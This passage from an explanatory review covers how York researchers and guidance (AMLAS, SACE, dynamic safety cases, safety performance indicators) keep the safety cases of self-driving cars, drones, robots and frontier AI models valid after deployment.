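The operator first assesses the impact on the safety case. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggest that a high rate of missed pedestrians may mean that the test or design evidence is wrong, the roads differ from those the developers expected, or the trigger is badly chosen. The problem may affect the whole fleet or only the cars in one region. Engineers review at least every branch of the argument that refers to the trigger. If the trigger was camera drift, they also review claims about any other subsystem that uses the camera.

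The operator then either rebuts the counter-evidence or acts on it. A rebuttal is a documented reason why the risk is still tolerable, for example that the car has other ways of detecting pedestrians, and engineers can add it to the dialectic argument. Without a rebuttal, the operator has to restrict the cars, perhaps by lowering their speed, keeping them out of certain environments or, in an extreme case, taking the whole fleet off the road. Engineers state the restriction at the top of the safety case and revise the case again once they have solved the problem.

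Two of the paper's suggested rebuttals are risky. One is that there have been no significant incidents, and the other is that the misses happened in unusual conditions that are unlikely to recur. Serious accidents are rare, so a fleet could become more dangerous for a long time before having one. Denney and Pai describe a similar danger called "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safeguards to improve performance and don't notice the growing risk because nothing goes wrong.

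Somebody also has to collect the data. For a self-driving car, that could involve manufacturers, fleet owners, independent garages and private owners, possibly in several countries. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy want a named organisation to be responsible and to review all the criteria regularly, even if no trigger has fired.

### The evidence so far

The paper's only evidence is this one simplified example. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy left three things to future work: having independent engineers carry out case studies, applying the method to other kinds of autonomous system, and observing whether the monitors are effective in operation. Nobody yet knew whether two teams would derive the same monitors from the same safety case, or whether the monitors would catch a problem in time.

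Part of the research took place in LOPAAS, a three-year project by York and two German research institutes, Fraunhofer IESE and Fraunhofer IKS. When the project ended, Fraunhofer IESE (2024) announced a reference safety architecture for autonomous vehicles and contributions to standards such as ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles. The announcement does not mention a trial of the monitoring method.

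York researchers have since applied dialectic arguments to a drone. In *A Dynamic Assurance Framework for an Autonomous Survey Drone*, Ryan Conmy, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Stefanakos (2024) examined two monitors in detail and linked one, for battery charge, to the assurance case. Their study extends the idea to another kind of system, but it is not an independent test, because Ryan Conmy helped devise the original method.

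Hawkins has also worked on making operational arguments easier to use. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (2024), Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson observe that much of the guidance on safety cases concerns the design stage. In *Practical Examples of a New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Cases* (2025), Fenn, Nicholson and Hawkins describe "operational claim points", which connect evidence from operation to the designers' risk arguments so that operators can concentrate on the parts relevant to them.

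Engineers in the German car industry applied the method to the indicators themselves. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* lists 11 challenges to the claim that SPIs keep a safety case valid, for example that a warning may come too late for anyone to respond. It proposes eight "meta-SPIs" to detect such failures. One detects serious losses that no lower-level indicator predicted. Another checks whether violations of an indicator recur before engineers have finished analysing the earlier ones. A meta-SPI can show engineers that they overlooked a danger, but only afterwards.

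In *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025) prefer a related technique called eliminative argumentation, in which engineers list doubts about a claim and try to remove them one by one. Most of the team work at Fraunhofer IESE, York's partner in LOPAAS. In their method, experts first score how far they accept each low-level claim and how much information they have about it. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, engineers examine the claim further and define an SPI for any doubt that only data from the road can settle.

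In their example of a car driving through construction zones, three claims exceeded the threshold of 0.2 and led to four SPIs. One SPI measures how often the car first detects an object too late. The SPIs have placeholders instead of numerical thresholds, and Laxman and colleagues left collecting field data to future work.

Their scoring helps a team with a large safety case decide where to start. But their formulas define uncertainty as 1 minus the experts' confidence, so a claim that experts confidently and wrongly accept gets no further scrutiny. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method would still examine that claim, because it covers every element.

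In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) derive indicators from safety cases for robots that work alongside people. They report that practical applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce".

### Starting from a model of the risk

Denney and Pai point out that monitoring whether an argument is still valid can show which part has failed but not how much the risk has changed, so they derive indicators from a model of how accidents happen. Their example is again the aircraft that taxis with a neural network. The model covers what could make the aircraft run off the side of the runway and the barriers that should prevent this, with a probability for each. One barrier disengages the neural network if the aircraft's position deviates too far or for too long.

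In Denney and Pai's illustrative figures, this barrier worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, an estimated reliability of 0.75. The indicator allows at most 2 failures in 10 taxi operations. Ten operations is a small sample, as 1,000 miles is for the pedestrian trigger. A barrier with a true reliability of 0.75 would exceed that limit about 47% of the time, by a calculation that is not in the paper. They deliberately set a stricter standard than the test average, which makes such alarms more likely.

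They limit the influence of chance by combining new data with old. Suppose an operator delays the disengagement to get more use out of the runway, and the barrier then fails 4 times in 10. The new estimate of its reliability is (24 + 6) / (32 + 10), or 0.71. Denney and Pai put this into the model, together with a higher estimate of how often something obscures the runway markings. The probability of running off the runway rises by 49%, from 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.39 × 10⁻⁵, but the event stays in the same risk category. If the operator also relaxes the emergency braking, the probability reaches 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, about 15 times the original figure, which breaches the safety target even if no aircraft has left the runway.

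A figure like this would help with the impact assessment, which Hawkins and Ryan Conmy leave largely to judgement. But it requires credible probabilities for rare events, and Denney and Pai's prototype uses only average values and doesn't carry the uncertainty through the model. Their taxiing model also has no entry for an unapproved software version or an outdated test report, both of which engineers would find by going through the argument. The two approaches are compatible, since Denney and Pai also attach indicators to claims and assumptions.

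### Updating safety cases for frontier AI

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, extends the idea to the most advanced general-purpose AI models. As *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes it, the paper proposes a Dynamic Safety Case Management System that partly automates revising a safety case. "Checkable Safety Arguments" and SPIs link the claims to live measurements. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate the system on a cyber-related safety case template. Their proposal is mainly for keeping claims and measurements connected as a model changes, whereas Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method is for choosing what to measure.

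Choosing what to monitor would be harder for frontier models. Developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, so they may not know which challenges to write down. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may not control updates or even hear about them, so it could not rely on a trigger for unapproved versions.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work at York, write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that research on safety cases for these models has so far concentrated on the decision to deploy. They want safety cases to cover a model's whole life, from choices about its training data to its withdrawal from service. Under one developer's safety framework, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commends this but asks for more detail on what would make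 an update necessary, which is the information a trigger provides.

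## What York's published guidance requires after deployment

The methods described so far are research proposals. Calinescu and Hawkins also helped to write York's published guidance, which sets out step by step how companies can build a safety case. In this guidance, AMLAS covers a single machine-learned component, such as the traffic-cone detector, and SACE covers a whole autonomous system, such as the car that carries the detector. Both are voluntary, but a developer who follows them must do everything marked with the word "shall", while notes and examples only clarify.

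### What AMLAS requires of a component in service

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the assurance of a machine learning component into six stages. The first two derive the component's safety requirements from the hazards of the whole system, and the next three cover data, training and verification. Stage 6 covers deployment, including what happens once the component is in service.

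Developers have to monitor their main assumptions for as long as the system operates, and limit the risk if one fails. In the AMLAS example, a pedestrian detector is meant only for daylight, so the car measures the light level and hands control to the driver when it gets too dark. The system also has to monitor the model's outputs and internal states for errors. Developers use test results to predict these errors, record them in an "erroneous behaviour log" and design the rest of the system to stay acceptably safe when they occur.

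In another example, a detector cannot reach its required accuracy of 80% on every image, so the car takes several in succession and accepts the majority answer. If the detector were right 70% of the time and its errors were independent, the majority of five images would be right about 84% of the time (this calculation is not in AMLAS). But successive images show nearly the same scene, so a detector that misses a pedestrian once is likely to do so again. If all five answers always agreed, the accuracy would stay at 70%. Independence is therefore the kind of assumption that developers have to monitor.

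Stage 6 ends with an argument pattern that makes two claims. The first is that the component meets its safety requirements once installed, which is supported by test results. The second is that it will continue to meet them in operation. To support the second claim, developers have to show that the design can detect and handle the predicted errors, and that the component's observed behaviour still satisfies the requirements. Hawkins and colleagues break the design claim down further, but not the claim about observed behaviour. They write that a complete safety case would need argument and evidence about operation, and refer readers to the programme's online Body of Knowledge.

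A dynamic safety case would begin with that undeveloped claim. Stage 6 doesn't specify how many errors should prompt a review or how to revise the safety case afterwards. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's triggers, published two years later, would provide much of this missing detail.

AMLAS grew out of a survey by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, which appeared in a journal in 2021. Stage 6 of AMLAS requires assumptions to be monitored, then refers readers to the survey for more on deployment. The survey reviewed existing methods, and AMLAS added mandatory activities and a way to turn their results into a safety case.

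### The 2025 version of the deployment stage

The 2021 document, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, promised an update with case studies. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's web page for AMLAS does not announce a second version. However, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a journal article, contains a rewritten Stage 6.

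| | AMLAS version 1 (2021) | Journal article (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Integrate the model, test the integration, write the argument | Record the deployment assumptions, check the hardware and software against them, test the integration, write the argument |
| Main record | Erroneous behaviour log | Deployment assumptions log |
| Claim about operation | The component continues to meet its safety requirements | A through-life process will acceptably manage any violated assumptions |

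The new log covers the hardware, sensors, software libraries, the inputs the model is likely to receive, and the strategy for detecting when the component is operating outside its safe scope. The new claim is easier to support, because a company can set up a good process before anything goes wrong. It is also weaker, because the process could work as planned while the component failed its requirements for a reason nobody had logged. Paterson and colleagues suggest using the log as evidence that the monitoring requirements are complete and correct. The log can show whether every listed assumption has a monitor, but not whether any assumptions are missing from the list.

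York's guidance distinguishes two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the component against its safety requirements while it runs, so that the system can switch to another component or mode if necessary. The guidance cites the example of Denney and Pai's work on the taxiing aircraft, which it describes as putting dynamic safety cases into practice. Offline monitoring looks for changes in the surroundings or the organisation that call the requirements themselves into question.

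The example of offline monitoring comes from software that helps to diagnose prostate cancer, to which Jia, Habli and others had applied AMLAS. The software is now in clinical trials and clinical use. During deployment, hazards emerged that nobody had identified at the design stage. In one, the software classified a sample correctly but marked too little of the tissue on its map, an error that a monitor counting only wrong classifications would have missed. The discovery led to a re-evaluation of the original hazard analysis.

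The article's main worked example, a road-sign detector, has no such operational phase. In Stage 6, the developers convert the model for the car's computer, using a lighter software library that stores the model's numbers less precisely, and then repeat the tests. The open questions that Paterson and colleagues list include monitoring that keeps the requirements and test evidence valid throughout the system's life, and they plan to extend AMLAS to continuous assurance.

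### Retrained models

In both versions, developers must repeat Stage 6 for every later update. A retrained model also needs new test results, which belong to Stage 5. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) points out that even a small change in the training data can affect a model unpredictably, so under current practice developers would have to repeat the whole of AMLAS.

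They propose repeating only the parts of AMLAS that a change affects, an approach they call transfer assurance. Developers first build the component with AMLAS and derive monitors from its safety case, much as in Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method from the same year. When a monitor detects a change, or the developers want to make one, people assess the change's effect on the safety case and may restrict the system's use or retrain the model. If they retrain it, they repeat part of AMLAS and update the monitors.

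Picardi and colleagues also suggest ways to find errors without labelled data. For example, if a car's GPS shows that it is on a British motorway and its camera detects a 30 mph sign, the detection is probably wrong. A moisture sensor could show when fog is too thick for the camera.

Another of their examples is a classifier that is 87% accurate and meets a certain kind of object once every 10 hours. It would misclassify the object about once every 77 hours. If the object began to appear every 2 hours, errors would occur about every 15 hours, even though the classifier had not changed. The proposed monitor counts how often the classifier reports the object, which requires no labels. However, the count would be too low if the classifier began to miss the object more often.

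The saving in effort would come from transfer learning, in which developers keep many layers of a neural network fixed and retrain the rest. Picardi and colleagues suggest that developers may not need to repeat the assurance work on old data and fixed layers. If a manufacturer retrained the cone detector this way, its earlier check that people had labelled the old images correctly would still hold, but the recall figure of 95.66% would no longer be valid, because changing a few layers can change any of the detector's answers.

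Picardi and colleagues do not yet have a strategy for assuring part of a model, or guidance on when to collect new data, relabel old data or restrict the system's use. The 2025 article cites their proposal as ongoing work, so it is not yet part of AMLAS.

### SACE and the rest of a system's life

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues published version 1.1, the current version of *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, in July 2026. In its eight stages, developers define where the system will operate, identify hazards, specify safe behaviour, derive requirements, design the system, manage failures, prepare for operation outside the intended conditions and verify the result. For machine-learned components, SACE refers developers to AMLAS.

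The top claim in the SACE argument is that the system is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life". Yet all the activities take place before deployment, and Hawkins and colleagues place operational safety management outside the document's scope. They support the top claim with two others, that the system is safe within its intended operating conditions and that it remains safe outside them. Neither addresses how the evidence will stay valid as parts wear out and software and traffic change over the years. A developer who followed SACE completely would have evidence for the system as deployed, but would need other guidance to keep that evidence current.

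The first version, by Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues (2022), came out before Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's monitoring method. Version 1.1 came out three years after it, but its change history lists only revisions to Stage 8, on verification, and a few minor edits elsewhere.

### Preparing for unintended conditions

Stage 7 is the part of SACE closest to run-time monitoring. In Stage 1, developers write an operational domain model, which describes the conditions in which they can show that the system is safe. In Stage 7, they prepare for the system to leave those conditions while it is still operating autonomously. For example, a flash flood might cover the road, or rain might turn to sleet and then snow around a farm robot that can't work safely in snow.

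The developers first analyse the hazards outside the model. For example, a drone blown out to sea may not be able to land safely on the water. They then decide how the system will detect the boundary. The system often cannot measure the boundary directly, so a car with a limit on rainfall might use its wiper sensor and treat the rapid setting as the limit. This is acceptable if the wipers reach that setting before the rain reaches the true limit. A drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h, with gusts of up to 20 km/h, might use a simpler limit of 12 km/h. Developers must also consider what happens if the system detects the boundary too early, too late or not at all, or switches rapidly back and forth.

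The system can be inside or outside its intended conditions, and operating autonomously or not, which gives four states. Developers next look for dangerous transitions between them. For example, a system should never start operating autonomously while outside its intended conditions. An autonomous ship in a channel of varying width might keep control where the channel is too narrow, or hand control to the crew before they are ready.

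Finally, developers choose a strategy that minimises the risk outside the model and verify that the system carries it out. Some systems can return to conditions the model covers, as a submersible that has sunk too deep can by rising, but a car can't change the weather. The system can sometimes hand control to a person, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that drivers have taken around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after a handover. At 70 mph, a car travels about 1.1 kilometres in that time. The handover in the AMLAS daylight example might therefore work at dusk but not at the entrance to an unlit tunnel.

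Stage 7 builds monitoring into the machine, but only for conditions that the developers wrote into the model. If the model for the self-driving car included "motorway roadworks in daylight" without describing the cones, the car would still be inside its intended conditions when it met the new cones. Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example of an office robot whose model includes walls but not their material, although some sensors can't detect translucent walls. More detail would help, but too much makes the analysis unmanageable. Stage 7 also would not reveal a badly retrained detector or tests that were too easy, because the car could fail without leaving its intended conditions.

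### Which research reached the guidance

Habli co-wrote the 2015 proposal, AMLAS and both versions of SACE. Hawkins is the first author of AMLAS and SACE. Calinescu co-wrote AMLAS and the survey behind it, but neither version of SACE. The contents of these documents show only a few direct links, and shared authorship does not prove that the guidance adopted a method.

Neither Stage 6 of AMLAS nor Stage 7 of SACE includes an activity in which software regenerates a safety argument, as it does in ENTRUST. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy cite SACE as guidance for writing the safety case from which their method starts, so here the guidance influenced the research. In their proposal, Picardi and colleagues credit the 2015 paper with showing the need to update safety cases in operation, but note that it does not address how to do so for machine learning.

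*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives an overview of five York processes, including AMLAS, SACE and SADA. SADA is for analysing the safety of an autonomous system's decisions. The paper cites the first DeepDECS paper, part of Calinescu's work on imperfect perception, as an example of how formal methods could help with this analysis.

The overview's main diagram includes a link labelled "Monitor and Update", but the text does not explain it. McDermid and colleagues list the ability to maintain safety through life among the issues that still need consideration.

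### The operator's side

The operator is responsible for most of the work that SACE leaves out. In *Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations*, McDermid and Parsons (2023) start from the operator's safety management system, which is the set of policies, procedures and training it uses to keep its work safe. A shuttle or drone may come with a generic safety case from its manufacturer, which the operator has to adapt to a particular campus or factory. McDermid and Parsons propose a systematic way to work out what must change in the operator's procedures.

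Some of the changes concern monitoring. The operator needs a procedure for when the radio link fails, regular analysis of safety performance, and agreements about who stores the data and who may see them. These agreements would also help the operator collect the data that Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's triggers depend on.

Operators also need procedures for testing software updates on site, reversing an update that causes trouble and running a fleet in which some vehicles have the old version. They have to tell staff how the machine's behaviour has changed, since a worker who has learned to predict one version may misjudge the next. After an accident, they have to preserve the state of the software and data for investigators.

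McDermid and Parsons also describe a change that the machine itself could cause. A farm vehicle that always chooses the same route over rough ground may turn the ground to mud, so the risk grows even though the software and the weather stay the same. They suggest that a digital twin, a computer model of the vehicle in its surroundings, may need to include the vehicle's decisions.

Their proposals are less specific about the safety case. They say the operator should review the site's existing safety case when the autonomous system arrives, but they give no procedure for tracing later data to particular claims in it. They describe the regular performance report as demonstrating that the system is meeting its safety targets. That wording could encourage confirmation bias because it fixes the report's conclusion in advance.

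The paper draws on SODA, York guidance on the safety of deployed autonomous systems, which was still in preparation in 2023. SODA would cover much of what SACE excludes, but it is not among the five processes in the 2024 overview. In setting out its scope, the 2026 version of SACE refers readers to separate guidance on machine-learned components and on legal and ethical questions, but not to any on operation.

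In 2025, Habli, Hawkins and five colleagues published the BIG argument ("balanced, integrated and grounded"), a broader framework that covers AI systems as a whole. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, it builds on AMLAS, SACE and York's ethics framework, PRAISE. Neither AMLAS nor SACE contains a full procedure for keeping a safety case valid in operation, so combining them does not by itself provide one.
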